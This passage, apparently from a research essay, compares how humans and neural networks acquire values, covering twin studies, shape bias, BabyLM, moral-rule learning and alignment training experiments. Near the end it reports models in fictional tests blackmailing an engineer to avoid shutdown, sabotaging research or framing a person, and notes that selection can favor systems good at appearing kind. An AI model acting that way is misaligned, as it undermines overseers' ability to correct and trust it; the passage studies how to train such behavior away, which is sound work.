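In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used behavior genetics to criticize shard theory. In that theory, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope had assumed that most brain circuits start out roughly random and that people build their values from a few crude inborn rewards. Miller called this a relatively "blank slate" theory. He granted that the slate is not completely blank in any serious theory, and that even strict behaviorists accepted an inborn liking for sugar.

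His main evidence was that nearly every psychological trait that differs between people is somewhat heritable. He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits, mostly from behavior and health, in which heritability averaged 49%. He argued that if all people had the same few rewards and their values otherwise came from culture, genes should explain little about who becomes religious or conservative.

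Miller added that genetic influence often grows with age. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He thought shard theory implied the opposite, because he understood it to mean that genes set up the reward system before birth and experience then takes over. Some heritable traits, such as parenting style, can't appear until adulthood. He also pointed to brain imaging that shows heritable differences throughout the cortex, the part of the brain that shard theorists describe as learning from scratch.

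Pope answered that he had never meant to defend a blank slate. His rough guess was that genes account for about half of the differences between people in any trait, including values. He described shard theory as explaining how genes have that effect. Genes can't hardwire a taste for ice cream, but they can make sugar more rewarding to some people than to others, and those people are then more likely to learn to love ice cream.

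Steven Byrnes replied that heritability could rise with age even if genes only set rewards. A person whose inborn rewards favor authoritarian ideas may never encounter them in a sheltered childhood. Adults meet more people and read more, so that person is more likely to come across the ideas later and find them appealing. This account fits 2009 research in which Peter Hatemi and colleagues found no clear genetic influence on political attitudes in adolescents, but a substantial one in young adults who had left home. Byrnes also expects inborn rewards to change as people mature, for instance at puberty.

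Byrnes answered that only the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random. Genes determine which regions connect to which, just as an engineer decides how the layers of a network connect before training. He guessed that describing all the inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything one adult likes would take millions or billions.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Turner argued that genes can't specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. Miller replied that animals have evolved many defenses against death, such as the jumping spider's extra eyes for spotting predators behind it. Turner didn't dispute this. He agreed that evolution made people afraid in dangerous situations but doubted that it could do so by locating an abstract idea in the brain.

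On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Pope how rewards for sugar or smiles could make one person pray more often than another, and Pope admitted that this was one of the more difficult things to explain. He suggested that genes could make awe more rewarding for some people, or could act through responses to simple sights and sounds that tend to go with religious gatherings. He thought inborn circuits might recognize awe from its overall pattern of brain activity, since researchers can classify emotions from electrical recordings of the brain with better-than-chance accuracy. This mechanism is possible, but he offered no evidence that the brain contains it.

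Heritability can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how genes influence values. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this with earrings. When only women wore them in America, wearing earrings was highly heritable because it correlated with a difference in chromosomes, even though the cause was a custom. Miller's evidence does rule out a version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and the same way of learning, but Pope and Byrnes don't hold that version.

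Pope's answer is a problem for the tolerance reading of van Merwijk's reply, which treats genetic variety as variety in learning biases. If genes affect values mainly through rewards, people may differ less in their learning biases than in what they find rewarding, so their ability to acquire workable ethics is weaker evidence of tolerance for different biases. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* suggests that genes affect both rewards and learning biases. It says genes can determine the brain's learning architecture and the settings of the learning systems in each region, as well as the reward system.

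### What everyone has in common

Heritability measures only how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences. In another of Block's examples, genes cause people to grow five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is low because most differences in it come from accidents. Similarly, an inborn response that made every child care about others would add nothing to the heritability of kindness.

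In the German twin study, for example, children rated benevolence about 4.8 on average and power about 2.4, on a scale from 1 to 6. Their parents also rated benevolence far above power. The twin analysis addresses why one child gives benevolence a 5 and another a 4, but it can't explain why nearly all of them prefer it to power. The reason could be genes they all share or a message they hear from every adult they meet. Kandler and colleagues note that parents may strengthen the same values in all families, which a study of differences between families would miss.

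For AI, what the German children's value profiles have in common matters more than how they differ. A developer would be glad to get any of these profiles and would care little which one. But the evidence behind the genetic reply is almost entirely about the differences.

### Small differences and large ones

Critics of shard theory argued that an AI probably lies far outside the human range of learning biases. An invented formula shows why success within that range is a poor guide. Suppose an upbringing scores 100 for a learner with average human biases, and that the score for other learners is

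score = 100 − 0.2 × d²

where d is the learner's distance from the human average, in standard deviations. About 95% of people lie within two standard deviations if the biases follow a bell curve. Their scores are at least 99.2, and a psychologist would reasonably conclude that differences in bias hardly matter. A learner 20 standard deviations away would score 20.

The true curve could just as well be flat, or the score could collapse at a distance of five. Human data can't distinguish these cases because they all look nearly the same close to the average. Nobody knows how far a given AI is from that average either, or whether a single scale could measure the distance. Tolerance within the human range therefore justifies testing how an AI responds to an upbringing, but is only weak evidence that it will respond well.

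In the discussion under *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, one participant worried that human-like conditions of learning allow too many sets of values. Several might work equally well in ordinary life, but a world that perfectly satisfied one could be terrible by the standards of another. The more sets of values one genome permits, the less a developer can count on a good result from imitating human learning in general. The developer would have to find out which features of an upbringing lead to better outcomes.

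### Choosing the best of 1,000

A defender of Turner's approach was optimistic because some people are much kinder to the powerless than others. If human kindness were already at its limit, the defender argued, people would hardly differ in it. Picking the kindest of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of selection, since each bit halves the group. Training can apply much more selection than that, so developers who understood the source of human kindness might increase it well beyond the human average.

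The table shows how much selection achieves if kindness follows a bell curve. The last column is for selection using a test that correlates at 0.5 with actual kindness.

| People to choose from | Bits of selection | Expected kindness of the best, in standard deviations above average | Expected kindness of the one who scores best on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
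| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Doubling the bits from 10 to 20 improves the result by only about half, and an imperfect test loses half of the gain from selection. The loss could be worse with people or AI systems that know what the test is for, because harder selection would also favor those who are best at appearing kind.

Selection can sometimes push a trait far beyond its original range. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began breeding corn for oil by choosing the ears with the most oil in each generation. After about a hundred generations, the oil content had risen from about 5% to about 20%, more than in any plant of the original crop. This is the best support for the 10-bit argument, since it shows that selecting on ordinary variation can produce extraordinary results. But the breeders could measure oil directly. They also worked with the same species throughout, so their success doesn't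 show that whatever makes some people kinder than others has a counterpart in a neural network.

### Who sets the rewards

Parents pass on their values without knowing anything about inductive biases. In an online discussion about giving AI systems something like a childhood, one participant sarcastically implied that a father only needs to pass on half his genes and a familiar environment.

The joke was that genes and environment mostly shape children's values. Children imitate adults who aren't paying attention to them, and growing up with plenty of food affects their outlook in ways nobody planned. The participant guessed that if parents deliberately tried to raise children who love playing the piano, about 35% of the children would, compared with 3% otherwise. So deliberate teaching has an effect, but most values pass from parents to children without it.

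Another participant replied that parents understand more than they realize. For example, a mother who sees her son scowl as he agrees to clean his room predicts that he will do it today for a snack, but not in a few years, when she has less to offer or threaten him with. Predicting how his behavior will generalize takes some knowledge of how he learns. After hearing the examples of imitation and food, this participant conceded that deliberate parenting was probably not the main factor.

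The German twin study supports the concession, since it found that parents' values had almost no effect on their children's beyond the genes they passed on. This is discouraging for AI developers. Parents, including adoptive parents, don't need to know much about how values form because their children are born with human genes. Developers have no such help, except for whatever a model learns from human text.

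The second participant also pointed out that if children differ in kindness because of their inborn rewards or learning settings, developers can choose both for an AI. Parents can't directly reward a generous thought in a child's brain. The participant claimed that someone with hidden devices for stimulating a person's brain could make that person care about baby-eating aliens within a week. Nobody has tried this, and the claim assumes that the devices could detect a charitable thought.

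Control over rewards is useful only if the developer knows which rewards to set. Twin studies can show that genes matter to benevolence without identifying any reward that produces it. Polygenic scores don't identify one either, since they add up thousands of variants with tiny effects, most of which have no known connection to any particular reward. This research gives a developer who wants to copy the inborn basis of kindness good reason to think that it varies between people, but almost no guidance on how to build it.

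## How far the learning biases of neural networks differ from human ones

For some tasks, researchers have measured how far neural networks' learning biases differ from human ones by giving people and networks the same ambiguous examples and comparing how they generalize. Most of this work is about pictures and language, and much less is about morality. Twin studies can't show how far a network lies outside the human range of biases, because they include only humans.

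### Shape and texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested people and four convolutional networks on pictures whose shape and texture matched different labels, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. When people gave one of the two labels, they chose the shape label 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22.1% of the time.

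In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture indicate the same label, so learners that rely on shape and learners that rely on texture both answer correctly, and the photographs don't reveal the difference between them. The two rules in the nursery school had the same effect.

But training could change the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues also repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures, with its architecture unchanged, classified images by shape 81% of the time.

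Larger networks have since come closer to people in their preference for shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape preference of 87% for one very large network. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that most of the vision-language models it covers, which take in both pictures and text, fell between the standard network and people.

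Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, based their method on research on human development. Newborns see blurrily, with little contrast or color, and their sight improves over the years. Lu and colleagues altered a network's training pictures to mimic this improvement from birth to age 25.

| Learner | Choices that follow shape |
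|---|---|
| Adults | 96% |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 88% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 22% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 81% |
| Most vision-language models tested in 2024 | 53–74% |
| Transformer with 22 billion weights | 87% |
| ResNet-50, simulated visual development | 90% |

The last row shows a successful transfer from human learning to machine learning. The method also increased shape preference in eight other architectures. Low contrast mattered most, raising shape preference to 73% on its own, compared with 41% for blur alone. The order of the stages also mattered, since shuffling them weakened the effect. However, a version that chose shape 83% of the time lost about four percentage points of accuracy on ordinary objects, while one that chose shape 70% of the time lost none.

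Some of the original gap may come from the test itself. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the mixed pictures had the misleading texture in the background as well as on the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from pictures at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, so it didn't depend heavily on texture. It kept only 28% when they cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Two networks trained with newer methods kept 62% and 65% on the shuffled pictures, and people kept 76%. People and networks both depended most on local shape, but to different degrees.

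Two other papers support this criticism. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) finds that removing texture from the background is enough to raise a network's shape score. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes large models that show no clear preference when tested on the mixed pictures but consistently prefer shape in a refined test.

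Models still differ from people in how well they recognize abstract shapes. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), people recognized shapes almost perfectly whether or not the shapes looked like a familiar object, but the models did much worse on shapes that didn't.

Tests with invented words come closer to value learning, because the learner has to work out what a new concept covers. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, told three models that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", then asked which word fit a yellow cube. From an early age, people usually go by shape in such cases. The models also leaned moderately toward shape, usually more with pictures than with written descriptions. Mentioning the color first in a description pushed them toward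 color.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared five models with 30 people. Each saw an object with an invented name, then an altered version of it, and rated whether the name still applied. Both groups were less willing to keep the name after a change in shape than after a change in texture. But the models kept applying the name to altered objects when people no longer did. Similar overgeneralization would matter more for a word like "consent" than for an invented object name.

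### The words a child hears

In language, the gap is easiest to express in terms of data. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while developers routinely train large language models on trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion words gets 100,000 times as many as a person at the top of that range.

BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on about as many words as a child might hear. The organizers of the first round, in 2023, reported that the winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words on a set of tests of grammar and language understanding. These results don't show that the small models could hold a conversation or answer questions as well as a large one.

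*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes more recent rules, under which the standard tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, up to ten passes through them, and unlimited computing power. Ten passes through the larger set amount to a billion words. The 2025 competition ranked systems separately on language tasks and on likeness to people. The model that won the 10-million-word track on language tasks learns by filling in hidden words and changes which words it hides as training proceeds. Children mostly have to predict a sentence from its beginning, so a good score doesn't imply that a model learns as they do.

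Making training more childlike has helped less in language than in vision. Many teams in the 2023 BabyLM round trained on simple text before harder text, mostly without success. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes a study in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar learning in English, French and German. It also says that only 39% of the text in the first BabyLM collections was developmentally plausible. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) adds that researchers don't agree on what a realistic collection would contain, and that the training methods often oversimplify how children learn.

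Small models are useful for studying bias. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that a model trained on about as much text as a child encounters depends mostly on its architecture, optimizer and starting weights. Training on a very large amount of text would hide much of their influence.

Children also learn from more than text. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) describes models that learned words from recordings of children's everyday lives. Noun relatedness in the models had a modest correlation with adults' judgments, of up to 0.31.

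### Languages that no one speaks

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that children are born with constraints on the kinds of grammar they can learn. In his view, language models show nothing about human learning because they learn impossible languages just as easily as real ones. An impossible language breaks rules that all human languages seem to follow, for example by putting a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb.

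In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models on English and on several distorted versions of it. The models learned the more natural versions more efficiently, so they had some preference for humanlike language. The strength of this preference depended partly on architectural details, such as how the model tracks word positions.

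*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the hardest versions were simply more complex or random. The hardest version put words in random order, so there was no grammar to learn. A preference for order over disorder is a very weak bias that nearly any useful learner would have.

The evidence from languages other than English is mixed but mostly counts against a humanlike bias. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that models learned each real language much as they learned its impossible variants, and that the English result did not carry over. *Anything Goes?* (2025) compared several languages and found that ease of learning did not separate real languages from impossible ones, although models generalized better on word orders that occur in real languages.

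There is also little data on how people handle impossible languages. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes an early experiment with Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. In 1993, Neil Smith and colleagues taught him Berber and Epun, an invented language with some impossible rules. He did well at Berber, but neither he nor a comparison group worked out an Epun rule that attached an ending to the third word of the sentence. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, German speakers did learn impossible rules, but a brain area associated with language became more active only as they learned real rules.

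These comparisons suggest that a network may learn rules that a child would never consider. A moral version of the Epun rule would be telling the truth in every third conversation. Parents don't warn children against such a rule, because no child would infer it.

### Which rules are simple

A common test of deep networks' bias toward simple functions uses functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If random network weights produced all of them equally often, no function would be likely to appear twice in a billion tries. But *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) explains that simple functions turn up much more often than complex ones, even before training. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that this bias is strong enough to offset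 the far greater number of complex functions.

People show a similar preference for simplicity when they learn concepts. In a 1961 study, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects that differed in shape, color and size into two groups of four. In 2000, Jacob Feldman showed that the difficulty of many such concepts closely follows the length of the shortest logical formula that describes them.

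| Rule for belonging to the group | Features needed | Typical difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|
| Black | One | Easiest |
| Black triangle or white square | Two | Fairly easy |
| At least two of: black, triangle, large | Three | Harder |
| An odd number of: black, triangle, large | Three | Hardest |

However, people and networks don't always find the same rules simple. The third rule in the table is easy for a learner that adds up evidence, since each feature gives one point and two points are enough. No such sum can express the second rule. In 1993, John Kruschke reported that standard networks of the time were too sensitive to boundaries based on sums and did not learn to ignore irrelevant features as people do. The order of difficulty for people can also change. A 2013 study by Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found that the advantage of the second rule depends partly on whether the instructions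 encourage people to look for rules.

A shared preference for simplicity is therefore a weak reason to expect children and networks to learn the same moral rule.

### What earlier training can change

Most of these differences concern networks that start from random weights. Developers teach values to pretrained models, so the objection that neural networks and humans have different learning biases may be out of date for these models.

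Griffiths and colleagues cite evidence that large language models can learn new logical concepts from a few examples and draw analogies about as well as people. Language models also make some human mistakes, such as often accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. In vision, Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on pictures together with text came closest to people in how much they relied on different features. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise reports that adding language to a classifier's training shifted its reliance from texture toward shape.

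Some people who work on alignment argue that human values are largely concepts people learn through language. If so, a model that learns from the same language may learn similar concepts, even though it is very different from a human brain.

The best-controlled evidence comes from *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). They meta-trained 430 networks from four architecture families, using practice on many small tasks to give each network better starting weights. In one task, a network saw five labeled objects and had to infer the concept behind the labels. From random starting weights, accuracy ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and how the objects were presented. After meta-training, it ranged from 82% to 86%.

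The changes were larger in recognizing characters from unfamiliar alphabets. Accuracy rose from 12% to 90% for transformers and from 74% to 95% for convolutional networks. But it rose only from 8% to 26% for the LSTM, an older type of network, so good starting weights did not fully make up for the architecture.

The acquired biases also failed outside the range of the practice tasks. In a clock arithmetic task, the networks practiced on clocks of up to 20 hours. Their average squared error was below 0.3 on these clocks, but above 50 for every architecture on clocks of 21 to 40 hours. One network kept producing curves like those it had practiced, even though the new examples clearly followed a different pattern.

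This result supports the argument from pretraining but also limits it. Earlier training can make very different networks learn familiar kinds of problems in similar ways. A pretrained model might therefore learn a familiar moral rule much as a person would but go badly wrong in a situation unlike anything in its training text.

### Putting a chosen prior into a network

Pretraining changes a network's biases as a side effect. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, changed them on purpose. Their method turns a prior that researchers have written down into starting weights:

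1. The researchers define a prior over artificial languages. They use a small set of building blocks, such as "join these parts" and "repeat this part one or more times", and give languages with short definitions a higher probability. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. It resembles English phrases like "under the vase on the table in the library".
2. They draw a language at random from this prior and generate two sets of sentences from it, one for training and one for testing.
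3. They copy the network, train the copy on the first set and measure its errors on the second.
4. They adjust the starting weights of the original network so that its next copy would make fewer errors after the same training.
5. They repeat this with a large number of languages. The original gradually becomes good at learning the kinds of language that the prior favors.

McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 artificial languages that were not in its training data. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program designed for the task. The network with the transferred prior needed only slightly more examples than the program, although it had the same architecture as the ordinary network.

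The transferred prior had a small effect on learning English. The researchers trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. Perplexity was 19.67 with the prior and 19.75 without it. The difference was larger for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, with a perplexity of 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it.

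If human moral learning depends on a particular prior, developers might be able to give it to a network in this way. The difference between children's biases and a network's would then make research on children useful, because that research would identify what the network needs. Someone would first have to describe the moral prior precisely enough to generate examples from it, and nobody has done that for human morality as a whole. Even then, the method would give the network a way of inferring rules without giving it a motive to follow them.

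McCoy and Griffiths also found that the transfer worked less well for transformers than for LSTMs. Ordinary pretraining was a poor substitute for their method, so developers can't rely on it to supply whichever human bias they want.

### Whether the need for data settles the matter

Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge an important reply to the argument from pretraining. A learner that needs trillions of words where a child needs millions can't have very humanlike biases, because good biases make it possible to learn from little data.

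Large language models train on far more text than the language a child encounters, which is strong evidence that the untrained network has different learning biases. Part of the gap has other causes, though, because a large language model learns programming, law and dozens of languages, which no child does, and a child can also learn by seeing, touching and asking people. But even models trained on only as much language as a child encounters usually need many passes through the text.

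The reply applies less to a model that has finished pretraining. Such a model can often learn a new word or task from a few examples in its prompt, so it may not need much data at that stage. A developer who wants to teach it a moral rule works with the biases it has after pretraining, not the ones it started with.

Whether pretraining has removed an unusual bias depends on what the text contained. In the nursery school, two informative observations were enough to make up for such a bias. Trillions of words contain a great many informative observations about grammar, but fewer about what a decent person would do with powers that nobody has had. On such moral questions, a bias from the architecture or optimizer could survive pretraining unnoticed.

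### How people work out what a moral rule covers

To compare how people and networks learn moral rules, researchers need to know how people learn them. A child sees only a few violations of a rule and has to guess how far the rule extends. In 2016, Shaun Nichols and colleagues proposed that people use the size principle, an idea from research on word learning. If two rules cover all the examples, the narrower one becomes more likely with each example, because the broader rule would probably have produced some examples outside the narrower one.

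Suppose teachers reprimand children for spilling paint. The rule could be narrow (don't spill paint) or broad (don't spill paint, and don't leave spilled paint on the floor). Assume that both kinds of violation are equally common, so the broad rule covers twice as many cases. The odds then follow

odds of narrow over broad = prior odds × 2ⁿ

where n is the number of reprimands, all of them for spilling. Three reprimands multiply the odds by 8, and ten multiply them by 1,024. A learner can conclude that leaving the paint is allowed although nobody has said so.

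The accuracy of the inference depends on how well the learner understands where the examples come from. In the nursery school, adults correct only the thefts they see, so a learner who knows this learns nothing from the lack of corrections for unseen thefts. Now suppose that half of all thefts go unseen, and that another learner with the same prior and data treats the corrections as a fair sample of all violations. After ten corrections, it would favor rule B, which forbids taking things only while an adult watches, by an extra factor of 1,024.

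Nichols and colleagues also found that people needed only one example of someone deliberately causing an outcome to infer that a rule forbids causing it but not allowing it. This bias could be innate, but in 2017 Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols gave evidence that experience can at least change it. People who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a fourth rule also forbade allowing one. The participants were adults, so the experiments don't show where the bias comes from in childhood. But if people learn part of their moral prior from the rules around them, a network could in principle learn that part from descriptions of the same rules.

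Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, offer a broader account of how a few observations could lead to general principles. In simplified form, a person in their model evaluates an outcome as

value = own welfare + sum of (weight × welfare) for each other person

The weights come from principles such as prioritizing relatives or treating everyone equally. Suppose a woman gives up $10 so that her brother gains $20, but refuses to do the same for a stranger. Her weight for her brother is at least 0.5, and her weight for the stranger is lower. A child who sees several adults make such choices can infer that relatives get more weight and apply this to families the child has never met.

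The model treats learning other people's weights and adopting weights of one's own as separate steps. Learners adopt the values of people they already value, and they also adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. For example, someone who becomes friends with a member of a distrusted group may start to value the whole group more. A network could learn other people's weights from text alone, but to adopt its own in this way it would already have to value somebody. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored the model by simulation, so it shows how people could learn morality but doesn't show that children learn it this way.

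### Moral judgments of people and models

Language models often give the same moral judgments as people. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. A correlation that high leaves little room for the model to disagree with the average person about ordinary cases, but it doesn't measure the differences between people, which averaging removes. Some of the scenarios may also have been in the model's training text.

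Language models and people differ in more ways on harder dilemmas. In a 2025 study, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, both groups preferred harm through inaction to harm through action, but this omission bias was stronger in the models.

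Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question to ask about the opposite choice. For example, a model might say no to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?" about the same case, which a person would rarely do.

Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without the additional training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. The models' omission bias resembles the human one, but they may acquire it in a very different way. The result also weakens the argument from pretraining, since later training can replace the humanlike tendencies a model learned from text.

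Another approach is to compare activity in brains and models. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used brain scans of people judging moral and immoral acts. They measured how well the internal activity of several small language models predicted the scans, then trained the models on some of the scans to see whether this improved predictions of the rest.

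Training on brain scans and moral judgments hardly changed how closely the models matched human brain activity. The best model's correlation went from 0.271 to 0.273, while another model's fell from 0.173 to 0.156. Adding the scans did not make the models better at moral questions than training on human judgments alone. The match was also no better in brain areas linked to moral reasoning than in visual areas, which served as a control. These results may be due to the small dataset and the older models, so they don't show that brain data could never help.

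### Why similar judgments are not enough

A model can agree with people about a dilemma because its training data includes what people say about such dilemmas. Its agreement shows that it can reproduce the human answer, but not that it would draw the same conclusion as a person from a new moral lesson. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because a chatbot's preference for inaction could reflect a cautious company policy that it learned the same way a new employee would.

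A better test would teach people and models the same unfamiliar rule. Researchers could show both groups one, three or ten violations that all involve causing harm, then ask whether the rule also forbids allowing harm. If both groups narrowed the rule at the same rate as they saw more examples, that would be evidence of similar learning. Allen and colleagues used invented words in their study, which shows that such a test is practical. They also found that word order changed the results, so researchers would need many versions of the test.

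Even a perfect match on this test might not predict what a model learns in training. Allen and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers generalized one way from examples in a prompt and another way from examples they were trained on. A model could draw the same conclusion as humans from three violations described in its prompt, but a different conclusion if it were trained on those three violations.

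## Whether findings about human moral learning predict how AI models acquire values

The most direct way to test the objection is to take a finding about how people acquire values, work out what it predicts for an AI model, and compare that prediction with what happened when developers trained one. A match is stronger evidence if someone could have made the prediction before seeing the result, because people can nearly always find some human parallel afterward. A match may also come from the human text in the model's training data, and then it may not hold in situations the text doesn't cover.

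### Explaining reasons to children

Many psychologists think that children take on a norm more firmly when adults explain the reasons for it than when they only punish violations. Martin Hoffman called such explanations induction, especially when they point out how the child's behavior affected someone else. In 1967, he and Herbert Saltzstein compared the moral development of seventh-graders with the way their parents disciplined them. Middle-class children whose mothers explained more and relied less on force tended to feel more guilt about wrongdoing and to be more considerate. Hoffman and Saltzstein found few such links among working-class children.

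In a 1996 study of 78 sixth- and seventh-graders, Julia Krevans and John Gibbs found that children whose parents relied more on explanation were more empathetic and helpful. The children's empathy seemed to account for the link between explanation and helpfulness. If so, explanations work partly through an emotional response that a language model may not have.

Correlations like these don't show that explanations cause good behavior. Parents may explain more to children who already listen, and parents who like to explain also pass on genes that may affect how their children behave. Experiments avoid these problems but are much narrower in scope. In 1969, Ross Parke punished young boys with a loud noise when they reached for certain attractive toys. Boys who also heard a reason, for example that the toys might break, touched them less once they were alone. Explanations may not be enough by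 themselves, though. In 1998, Robert Larzelere and colleagues found that reasoning with toddlers worked better when mothers sometimes combined it with punishment.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that giving a child a reason helps them obey a simple prohibition for a short time. The evidence that explanations produce lasting values is weaker.

### Explaining reasons to a model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a comparison that looks similar. In earlier tests that used fictional dilemmas, some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. In three tests, they tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

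The researchers first had Claude write responses to tens of thousands of similar temptations and kept about 10,000 in which it didn't give in. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples helped only a little. They then had Claude write new responses with instructions to think carefully about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. The behavior in these examples was the same, but the responses more often discussed why it was right.

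| Added training data | Approximate size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Harmful actions in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Examples that also discuss the ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of this kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

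In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. Although the assistant never faced that choice itself, this small dataset worked as well as one 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests. It also did best on a broader assessment of misbehavior.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

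These results point in the same direction as the research on children, but the two comparisons differ. Neither of the main datasets used punishment, so the experiment compared examples that discuss reasons with examples that mostly don't. Parents also give reasons to a child, whereas this model learned to produce reasons itself. The added instructions may have changed more than the reasons, for instance by making the responses more cautious. In one sample from Kutasov and colleagues, a model trained on the advice data writes out five options and weighs them before it accepts being shut down. A habit of writing about ethics first could improve the model's decisions even if its motives haven't changed.

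Kutasov and colleagues found this result by trying many versions of the data, not by predicting it from the human finding. They wanted the advice data to differ from the tests so that an improvement would be more likely to carry over to other situations. In 2019, Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues found that high school students who gave study advice to younger students got slightly better grades themselves. The parallel is easy to see in hindsight, but nobody could have worked out from such studies that 3 million tokens of advice would work as well as 85 million tokens of practice.

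Training on human text probably explains part of the match. Pretraining data includes many examples of people reasoning about right and wrong, and of what people who reason that way usually do next. Examples that include reasons may therefore give a pretrained model more information about which kind of person to imitate.

### Stories with good role models

Some evidence suggests that stories, another way to teach values, can influence children. In 2014, Kang Lee and colleagues left children aged 3 to 7 alone with a toy they had promised not to look at, then read them a story before asking whether they had peeked. Children were more likely to admit it after the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, in which honesty earns praise. *Pinocchio* and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which lying ends badly, made no clear difference. The experiment recorded a single answer from each child shortly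 after the story, so it provides little evidence about lasting honesty.

Developers can train a model on stories in midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar with fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. Training on about 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced harmful actions, even though none of the stories was written to resemble the blackmail tests. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in settings that reward harmless behavior.

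In one part of this work, the researchers did reason from human psychology in advance. They generated about 12,000 stories whose characters set healthy boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. They expected the model to generalize from these stories as a psychologically healthy person might. Adding the stories reduced harmful actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The prediction succeeded but was loose, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge.

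OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. It compares three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose well in fictional scenarios. Another trained on the same number of documents in which AIs choose badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

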